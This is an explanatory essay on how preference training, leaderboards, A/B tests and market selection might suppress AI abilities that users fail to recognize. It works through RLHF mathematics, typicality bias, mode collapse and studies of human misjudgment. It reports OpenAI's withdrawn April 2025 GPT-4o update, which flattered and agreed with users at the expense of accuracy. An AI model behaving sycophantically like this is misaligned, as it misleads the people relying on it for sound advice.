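# Does selection by users and markets remove AI abilities that people cannot recognize?

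## How AI models are selected, and what losing an ability would mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from text and then from people's approval. Developers pay raters to compare a model's answers, then train the model toward the answers the raters prefer. Volunteers vote on public leaderboards, companies test new versions on some of their customers, and customers decide what to use and pay for. Each of these is a form of selection, a process that keeps, strengthens or spreads some outputs or models over others according to a score. The scores come from people, who can't always tell which of two answers is better. So a model might have abilities that its users fail to recognize, and selection might remove them.

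Suppose a bakery owner asks a chatbot how many loaves to bake each morning. A loaf costs $1 to make and sells for $5, and unsold loaves are thrown away. The plain answer is to bake as many as the shop sells on an average day. A better answer, the "percentile answer", is to bake enough to meet demand on 80% of days, because another loaf is worth baking as long as its chance of selling is above 1 in 5. The owner sees a sensible sentence in the first case and an odd paragraph about percentiles in the second. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 20, the plain answer gives 100 loaves and the percentile answer gives 117, which earns about $12 a day more on average. But daily profit has a standard deviation of roughly $60 to $80 under these plans, so the owner would need many months of records to notice the difference.

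The recognition gap is the difference between how good an output is and how good its judge thinks it is. The gap is wide when this owner judges the percentile answer but close to zero when someone who plans inventory for a living judges it, so it depends on the judge as much as on the answer.

### Preference training

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model with one that has had further training, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive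 order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Pretraining text includes writing by both bakers and inventory planners, so a base model can plausibly produce either bakery answer.

Developers next train the model on example questions with good answers. They then collect preference data, records of which of two or more outputs a person chose or rated higher. Most of the judges are paid raters, though developers also use the choices of ordinary users and other AI models. A rater sees a prompt, two answers and instructions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the raters' labels as judgments that depend on their instructions, culture and available time, and warns that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Raters may also prefer familiar wording when two answers are equally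 correct, which *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls typicality bias.

These records contain little information. Lambert points out that the winning answer only has to beat its rival, and both may be wrong. Some early rating screens offered eight grades of preference, but training kept only which answer won. The record is therefore the same whether a rater rejected the percentile answer because they thought it was wrong or because they couldn't follow it.

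Developers can't put every training output in front of a person, so they train a reward model on the preference data to predict human approval. It is usually a language model with an altered last step, which makes it produce a single number for each answer. The Bradley–Terry model links these numbers to choices. If answers A and B have scores sA and sB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

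Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so if raters undervalue both bakery answers by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Raters start to prefer the plain answer only when the better answer's recognition gap exceeds the plain answer's by more than the real difference in quality. Suppose the percentile answer deserves a 2 and the plain one a 1, but raters score them 0 and 1. Fair judges would pick the percentile answer 73% of the time, but these raters pick the plain one 73% of the time, and the reward model learns to do the same.

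In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Human approval is rarely the only signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and fit with the company's written rules alongside whether users like an answer, and developers increasingly add verifiable rewards, which come from checks such as software tests.

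If developers push RLHF too hard, the outputs degenerate. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well and ends in badly wrong answers. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians who introduced the measure.) Training then maximizes

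reward − β × (KL distance from the reference model)

where β sets the price of distance. This objective has an exact solution: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the two bakery answers equally often, and the reward model puts the plain one a single point ahead. With β at 0.2, the plain answer ends up about 148 times as common as the other. With β at 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as common.

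The percentile answer's probability never reaches zero in this solution, which is some reason to doubt that preference training erases abilities outright. But the solution assumes that the model can set each answer's probability independently. In a real network, all answers depend on shared weights, so a change that favors one answer can disturb others.

The KL penalty also only weakly protects rare answers. It averages over the answers that the new model gives, so the answers it has stopped giving hardly count. If the reference model gives the percentile answer 1 time in 100, and training removes it completely while leaving the rest in proportion, the KL distance is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01. Removing an answer that the reference model gives half the time would give a distance of about 0.69.

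### Leaderboards, A/B tests and the market

The best-known public leaderboard belongs to Arena, a company that grew out of a research project at UC Berkeley. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site then reveals the names. Arena ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry formula, this time with one score for each model. Under the leaderboard policy of LMArena (Arena's former name), a public model stays in testing for about 3,000 votes, or fewer if its rank settles early. Those votes cover every subject. If one prompt in a thousand calls for something like the percentile answer, only about three votes involve it, and even perfect judges would hardly change the model's rank.

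Votes on Arena affect which version of a model a developer picks. Arena tests unreleased variants under codenames, and its *FAQ* tells visitors that their votes can influence "which models move forward". Votes also affect training indirectly, because Arena shares some of the feedback with developers. It sells them analysis of its users' judgments too, a service that brought it to $100 million in annualized revenue within eight months, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

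In an A/B test, a company gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behavior. The judges are ordinary users doing their own tasks, and most see only one version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use to decide which version to ship. For an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, OpenAI built many candidates, kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times, users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI shipped that month's update even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. It withdrew the update within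 days because the model was sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

An A/B test doesn't measure the bakery's profits. If the owner finds the percentile answer confusing and presses thumbs-down, the company records a failure, and the extra $12 a day the owner earns never appears in its data. These clicks can also affect the model's weights, since OpenAI used thumbs data as a reward signal in training the April update.

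Market adoption is the slowest and bluntest filter. Individuals and companies judge a whole product, including its price, speed, reputation and manner, and they show their judgment by paying for it and continuing to use it. Their choices affect which products survive and what their makers build next. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot is buying something close to a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. But quality, recognized or not, may have little to do with whether a product succeeds. Lambert calls OpenAI's GPT-4.5 largely a failure as a consumer product because it was too big to serve to millions of people. Commercial pressure also affects how models are designed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's product head declared a "Code Orange" over competition.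 The new GPT-5 wasn't connecting emotionally enough with users, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Suppressed, erased or never shipped

The claim that selection has "pruned" an ability can mean several things, which call for different remedies. An ability here is something a model can do under some prompt, sampling method or light further training, even if it does not do so by default. Expressed behavior is what the model does by default in ordinary use, and it is all that users can judge.

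A suppressed ability is still in a model's weights but rarely shows in its behavior. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like a clear case. AI judges scored 49 models' emotional-support conversations on nine scales, one of which measured whether a model holds back advice when it should. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, that score fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average over all nine fell by only 0.32. When the researchers told GPT-5 to listen and not to solve, its score rose by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's default, so GPT-5 had been able to hold back advice all along. The study doesn't establish why the default changed, so it is evidence of suppression but not evidence about whether user approval caused it.

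An erased ability is one that prompting, repeated sampling and light further training can no longer bring back. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) offers a usable test, devised for the deliberate removal of dangerous abilities. Under this test, removal is complete when restoring the ability takes about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Restoring an ability can also take fewer resources, so there is a wide range between easily recovered and erased. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the prompt recovers about two thirds of a base model's variety in creative writing. The remaining third may be erased or may just need a better prompt.

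A low score alone can't show whether a model has lost an ability or has only stopped using it. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) on finding a route through city streets, in which models learned from fixed examples with directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". Accuracy fell from 80.8% before the training to 1.3% after it. Lambert writes that the training destroyed the spatial reasoning the model already had. That may be right, but the drop would look the same if the model still had the reasoning and a newly learned habit kept it from using it. Researchers could only tell which had happened by trying to restore the ability.

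An ability can also become unavailable to the public because the version that had it was never released. The company may still have that version's weights and can return to them, as OpenAI did when it replaced the April update with an earlier GPT-4o. People outside the company cannot recover the ability with any prompt.

Suppression is the mildest of these outcomes, but it can still amount to a loss in practice, because users have to know what to ask for. A grieving person can tell a chatbot to just listen, but the bakery owner can't request the percentile rule because they have never heard of it. Most people get the default, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default can't capture every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

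### What the argument has to establish

The worry that selection destroys unrecognized abilities depends on three claims: people misjudge quality, their misjudgment shapes models, and models then lose the abilities people overlook. Each claim could be true even if the next is false.

To show that people misjudge quality, researchers need a measure of it that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, such as a software test, a proof or the bakery's books. They can then let people choose blind and see how often the worse answer wins. The errors must tend to favor answers that look competent or familiar, because random errors largely cancel over thousands of comparisons. The argument fails if people's choices track measured quality or miss it only at random.

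The clearest evidence that misjudgment shapes models would come from comparing two models trained identically except for their preference data, and finding that the outputs shifted toward whatever the raters overvalued. Real products seldom allow such a comparison. OpenAI thinks that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users probably contributed to the sycophancy of its April update, but the update included several other changes, and the company calls this an early assessment. The claim would be wrong if other signals, such as correctness checks, reliably outweighed the raters' errors, or if developers noticed the errors and corrected for them.

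Testing whether selection has removed an ability requires experiments on the selected model. Researchers would first have to show that the model had the ability before selection. They would then try to bring it back with prompts, repeated sampling and a little training, and compare the effort with that of teaching the ability from scratch. One success would show that the ability was not erased, as when an instruction got GPT-5 to hold back advice. A failure is weaker evidence, because an untried prompt might work. An ability could also be lost because the versions that had it were never released. This is even harder for outsiders to study, because they would need to compare the rejected candidates with the winner, and LMArena publishes scores only for models that reach the public.

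## How well people recognize a better answer

Programming is a convenient place to test whether people pick the better of two answers, because anyone with a computer can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. They then showed 12 programmers ChatGPT's answers next to human ones. The programmers failed to spot a wrong answer 39% of the time, even though all of them tried out some of the code. Knowing the topic well made no significant difference. Seven of the 12 said that logical-sounding explanations and easy-to-read solutions had misled them.

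They still preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's, it contained errors in 77% of cases, so roughly 27% of all their choices went to a faulty answer. That is a lot, but a reward model trained on these choices would have learned to favor the human answers. (The sample is tiny, and the model, GPT-3.5, is several generations old.)

People did far better with questions about medicines. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator each compared physicians' advice on drug treatment with ChatGPT's in 70 cases, and all three preferred the physicians' advice at least 97% of the time. They agreed much less about which of ChatGPT's answers contained factual errors. The beginner flagged 46% of them, the advanced evaluator 33% and the expert 56%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better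 than chance, was 0.94 for which answer was better and 0.49 for which answers contained errors. So people can often recognize the better answer without being able to identify the errors in the other one.

The choice is harder when both answers come from AI. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators made 96 comparisons between the final answers of two versions of an AI assistant. They called 39 of them ties. In the other 57, they picked the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72%. A language model computed that score, so some of the 16 mismatches may be the model's mistakes rather than the annotators'.

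### What makes a wrong answer convincing

Raters' mistakes do the most harm when they consistently favor one kind of answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone biases raters. They gave several models a hidden instruction to respond either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, and paid crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers also marked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal tone, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less.

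The crowdworkers were paying attention, since they marked down an answer over 97% of the time when Hosking and colleagues had inserted it from a different question. A reader can see at a glance that an answer is off topic, but has to look things up to find a factual error. Overall quality scores from another group of crowdworkers also show this difference. A refusal to answer lowered the score the most, and a factual error lowered it much less.

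Doctors know a great deal and can look things up, but they also respond to cues such as citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then with advice from a language model. When the advice had no supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 34% of the time, and those who had been right switched to wrong advice 8% of the time. With a supporting citation, the figures were 77% and 65%. Physicians accepted both kinds of advice more often when it had a citation, and the increase was larger for wrong advice. Citations weren't assigned at random, so the questions with and without them may differ in other ways. Overall, physicians were more accurate with the model's help.

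### Lay readers against experts

Most people can't check a medical answer, so researchers use experts' ratings as the standard. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had four physicians grade the accuracy of 150 answers by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers then showed 96 online participants a selection of these answers, mixed with answers written by doctors, without naming the source. Participants called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They accepted accurate AI answers more often than inaccurate ones, but a difference of eight percentage points is not much protection against bad medical advice.

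But the physicians who graded the AI answers for the main experiment may have been harsh, because they knew the source. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers well below the doctors' answers, while a separate group who didn't know it rated the two about the same. Some of the "inaccurate" answers that participants accepted may therefore have been fine.

People who prefer AI to a professional aren't necessarily mistaken. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on lawyers'. But willingness to act doesn't measure whether the advice was sound, and lawyers don't normally answer in one paragraph. In medicine, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of many studies, reports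 that patients often liked the extra detail in AI answers and that clinicians generally found no major harmful errors in them. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and lay users both rated AI replies above those of human therapists. But the therapists were reluctant to recommend the AI for more than general information, so they may not have put much trust in their own ratings.

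In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to people's posts about their troubles, sometimes as a friend and sometimes as a therapist. The friend replies more often endorsed the poster's version of events, for instance by agreeing that somebody else was to blame, and less often suggested another way to see it. Two clinically trained raters and 94 American adults then looked for endorsement in a sample of replies. By majority vote, the adults found 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. The adults also rated the friend and therapist replies as about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

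This is good evidence that readers overlook a real difference between replies, but weaker evidence that they'd choose the worse one. Endorsement is sometimes the right response, because somebody else can be to blame. The study didn't follow anyone to see which replies helped, and the clinicians agreed only moderately on what counted as endorsement.

Lay judgment looks worse in two other comparisons. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) concerns advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Experts labeled 22 answers "perfect", but participants rated those answers no higher than the imperfect ones. Ten of the 22 came from GPT and only two from Aimee, a chatbot whose answers gave participants the most confidence and seemed easiest to follow. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026),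 crowdworkers and experts rated summaries on four criteria. On a scale where 0 is chance level, agreement between the two groups was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, and negative for consistency and fluency. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied. The crowdworkers may have based all four scores on one vague impression of each summary.

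Lay people and experts disagree partly because studies ask them different questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) asked physicians whether AI answers were accurate and safe, and asked lay people whether the same answers were trustworthy and easy to understand. An answer can score well on one set of questions and badly on the other without either group misjudging it. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), answers by physicians got a perfect 5 from experts and between 2.1 and 2.5 from patients. If the patients were rating how well they understood the answers, their low scores may have been correct.

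Creative writing has no answer key. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, gave non-expert readers poems by famous poets and ChatGPT's imitations of them. The readers did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart, and they rated the AI poems higher. Porter and Machery suspect that the AI poems were simpler and so easier to appreciate. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* describes an earlier study in which readers recognized human poems as human 53% of the time and did worse than chance on AI poems. Preferring the AI poems is an error only if a difficult poem by Emily Dickinson is better than an easy imitation, and readers can disagree about that without getting any facts wrong.

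### When the experts are wrong

Experts' own solutions can also be worse than the answers they are grading. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from specialists, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, but its score looked lower at first because several of its correct answers disagreed with the specialists' solutions. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in those solutions, and Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case once the specialists had corrected their work.

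The correction was possible because numerical answers made the disagreement obvious and the specialists were willing to redo their calculations. A rater comparing two chatbot answers normally doesn't see such a clear disagreement or redo any work. If the specialists had only voted for the better solution, Astra would have lost repeatedly. Even with this check, any mistake that a specialist and Astra both made would have passed as a correct answer.

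Where no calculation can settle the matter, experts often disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports that AI systems had produced, and two experts who judged the same pair chose the same report only 58% of the time. Coin flips would give 50%. This sounds hopeless, but suppose that each expert independently picks the better report with probability p. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

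p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this equal to 0.58 gives p = 0.7. So experts who agree only 58% of the time could each be right 70% of the time, and a majority of five such experts would be right 84% of the time. The calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent. If they share a prejudice, they could agree more often and be right less often.

### Judging a tool by using it

Customers rarely compare two answers side by side. They use a product for a while and decide whether it helps, and in the best-known test of that kind of judgment, users thought a product had helped when it had slowed them down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 software developers, who brought 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI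 tools for each task. The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%, but the tasks with AI took 19% longer.

The evidence against the developers' impression came from hours they had logged themselves. But no developer did the same task twice, so someone who finishes a bug fix in two hours with AI doesn't know whether it would have taken 100 minutes without it. Similarly, the bakery owner can't isolate the benefit of the percentile answer in the books.

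The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR, the research group that ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for ten developers from the original trial and 4% less for the newcomers, though both estimates are also consistent with no effect (METR, February 2026). Developers had also become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them by hand, and these were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR thinks developers are now likely to be faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

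We still don't know whether developers have become better at judging how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and is confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about METR's 2025 trial. That trial is the only study METR knows of that has compared developers' impressions with measurements of the same people on the same scale.

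People can also fail to notice that a company has replaced the model they are using. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs with the help of one of two face-recognition models. The newer model found 76% of the correct matches, and the older one found 54%. After each search, participants guessed whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

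The same people still rated the newer model higher. Without knowing which model was which, they rated the newer one's accuracy 34 on average and the older one's 18, on a scale from −100 to 100. A company that looked only at the average rating would have kept the better model, even though hardly any single user could have explained why it was better. The users benefited less from the improvement than they might have. They found 63% of the available matches with the newer model and 56% with the older one, and were no better at avoiding false matches.

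A newer model doesn't always get higher ratings, even from experts. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters scored GPT-4o's replies to people seeking advice on their well-being slightly above GPT-5's on almost every dimension except sycophancy. The experts may have missed something good about GPT-5's replies, or GPT-5 may simply be worse at giving this kind of advice. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-5 also scored below the older GPT-4.1 at emotional support in Huang and colleagues' results.

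### Better but unfamiliar

Nearly all of these studies concern answers that are hard to check. The percentile answer raises a different difficulty, because the bakery owner has never come across the idea behind it. A famous example of an unfamiliar idea that proved good comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about 1 time in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

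If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on commentators' approval, move 37 would probably have counted against it. But the commentators' doubts were reasonable, because most strange moves are bad. In the fourth game, AlphaGo again played moves that looked like mistakes. This time they were, and it lost. Someone who distrusts every strange move will usually be right but will miss the rare good one.

People can learn to see this kind of quality if someone shows it to them. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for ideas missing from human games and picked positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters tried to find the best moves, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions built on the same ideas. All four did better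 on the new positions. The sample was small, though, and some of the improvement may have come from ordinary practice. The grandmasters also knew that AlphaZero was a strong player, so they had good reason to take its puzzling moves seriously.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, had 142 researchers each score 15 medical research proposals. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. This is the best evidence here that experts give unfamiliar ideas lower scores, but nobody can say how far these scores were mistaken, because there is no record of how well each project would have worked. Reviewers who know that novel research often fails will score it lower for that reason.

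Judgments of AI's "taste" in research are open to the same doubt. Chandra and colleagues write that when they asked AI agents for new physics problems, the agents focused on details that a human might find uninteresting. They say this is an impression from experience that they can't quantify. Physicists may well be right that the problems are dull. But a physicist who dismisses a proposed problem has no exact answer to check that judgment against, unlike the experts whose subtle errors Astra exposed.

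Ordinary readers also learn from feedback, though not completely. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI, and found the AI's more readable about 70% of the time. They tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, but those who got feedback partly unlearned this. They learned about the texts' origin rather than their quality, but the experiment shows that people can stop trusting a misleading cue when someone tells them it has misled them.

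### When the gap is wide

The recognition gap depends largely on how much work it takes to check an answer. Checking whether an answer is on topic takes a glance, checking code takes minutes, and checking a plan for a baking business takes months of accounts. When checking takes more work than people are willing to do, they rely on cues such as confidence, citations and easy reading. These cues are useful as long as good answers have them more often than bad ones. The physicians were misled because wrong advice could also come with a supporting citation.

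How much damage the gap does depends on whether judges make different mistakes or the same one. By Condorcet's jury theorem, collecting more votes corrects random mistakes but makes shared ones more likely to win. If experts are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of 101 of them would almost never be wrong. But if a confident tone misleads so many people that each judge has only a 40% chance of picking the better answer, a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 only about 2% of the time.

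Feedback narrows the gap if it arrives soon and is easy to interpret. A Go game ends with a winner the same day, so professionals could revise their opinion of move 37 almost immediately. A developer gets feedback on every task but can't separate the effect of the AI from the difficulty of the work, and a patient who follows bad advice may recover anyway.

Judges who know the subject also narrow the gap, but only if there are enough of them. If a developer counts every rater's vote equally and only 1 rater in 20 plans inventory for a living, the plain bakery answer still wins.

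## How preference training favors the familiar

When raters share a taste for familiar wording, preference training can pass that taste on to the model in an exaggerated form. Zhang and colleagues worked out how large the exaggeration would be. They assume that raters reward an answer partly for its quality and partly for its familiarity:

r = r_true + α log π_ref + ε

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and π_ref is the probability that the base model gives that answer. That probability serves as a measure of familiarity, because the base model learned to predict ordinary text. The number α is how much raters value familiarity, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

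The next step is to put this reward into the exact solution for RLHF, in which the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). The exponential splits into three factors. The noise factor is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The familiarity factor, exp(α log π_ref / β), equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref already in the solution gives

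π* ∝ π_ref^γ × exp(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where π* is the trained model's probability and ∝ means "is proportional to". If raters don't care about familiarity, α is 0, γ is 1, and the model keeps only the base model's own leaning toward common answers. Any positive α pushes γ above 1 and strengthens that leaning.

Suppose the base model gives the plain bakery answer 100 times as often as the percentile answer, the percentile answer is better by 3 points, and β is 0.5. The quality factor favors the percentile answer by exp(3/0.5), or about 403 to 1. With α at 0, the percentile answer ends up about 4 times as common as the plain one (403/100), with about 80% of their combined probability. With α at 0.5, γ is 2, so the plain answer's 100-to-1 advantage in the base model grows to 100², or 10,000 to 1, and the percentile answer's share drops to about 4%.

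Raters in the second case still prefer the percentile answer. Their taste for familiarity adds 0.5 × ln(100), or about 2.3 points, to the plain answer's score. That cuts the percentile answer's lead from 3 points to 0.7, so raters would choose it 67% of the time instead of 95%. The reward model would rank the two answers correctly, but a lead of 0.7 is too small to overcome the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a base model that rarely gives the percentile answer. In this case, weakening the penalty by setting β to 0.1 would raise the percentile answer's share to 91%.

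Despite the bias, the better answer becomes the more common one when its real advantage in quality exceeds (α + β) × ln(100), which is 4.6 points with these numbers. At 6 points it gets 94% of the probability the two answers share. The rarer the answer is in the base model, the better it has to be. If the plain answer started out 10,000 times as common, the percentile answer would need an advantage of 9.2 points.

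### How strong the taste is

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical answer in each pair got the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimate of α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other got the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time.

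These estimates can't go directly into the formula for γ, so the bakery numbers are only illustrative. The formula uses the log probability of a whole answer, while the estimates use the average per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For two answers of 200 tokens each, the difference in totals is 200 times the difference in averages, so an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to about 0.003 on the total.

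The effect can still matter, because whole answers can differ greatly in probability. A 59% win rate corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.35. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the ratio of the more typical answer's probability to its rival's by exp(3.5), or about 33.

The raters may not have been making a mistake. Typical text may be easier to read, which can make an answer more helpful. The regression also doesn't control for length, which may affect both ratings and typicality. In four other preference datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. They couldn't match most of those pairs for correctness, so the result may partly reflect a preference for correct answers, to which a base model may also assign higher probability.

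### Why outputs narrow

Equally good answers have the same r_true, so training favors the more familiar ones. Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, γ is 6, and the trained model gives them about 95%, 4% and 0.4% of the time. This narrowing of a model's outputs to a few typical ones is called mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues print three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man named Liam is left behind.

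Preference training can cause mode collapse even when raters don't prefer familiar text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF also exaggerates any majority preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of two synonyms and the reference model uses both equally often. The odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5^(1/β) to 1 in the trained model, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. With β at 0.1, the model uses the majority's word about 98% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward naturally leads to collapse and that the KL penalty only limits it. If so, training would narrow models even if raters had no bias toward typical text.

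Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how far one-sided training data can move a model. They trained copies of the same models toward opposite sides of six cultural-value disputes, such as individualism against collectivism, and kept everything else the same. Models trained directly on the chosen answers picked the trained side on nearly all new questions after seeing only a small fraction of the data. RLHF also shifted the models' defaults, and the shift carried over to new topics and to answers in the models' own words. The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer represented that side.

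This experiment is close to an ideal test of whether raters' preferences shape models, because the copies differ only in which answers the training favored. But the training signal was usually unanimous, whereas real raters seldom all agree, and the training concerned value disputes, in which neither side is mistaken. The experiment shows that a consistent error could spread through a model, but not that raters' actual errors are consistent enough to do so.

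Much of the narrowing happens before developers use any preference data, during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by Tülu 3 70B at each stage of training, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and to 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preference data without a separate reward model. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the raters' choices could have any effect.

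The stage of training at which a model loses variety depends on the examples it learns from. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training. Think, which learned from reasoning written by just two other AI models, lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning in supervised fine-tuning and only another 4% in DPO. Instruct, which learned from a broader mix of sources, lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and 23% in DPO. The two versions kept similar shares of the original variety in the end, 38% for Think and 34% for Instruct. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from a partly trained Think.

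Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems, so most of the narrowing there came from making fewer mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. In fiction, both Olmo versions wrote stories that were far more alike than the base model's, yet an AI judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time.

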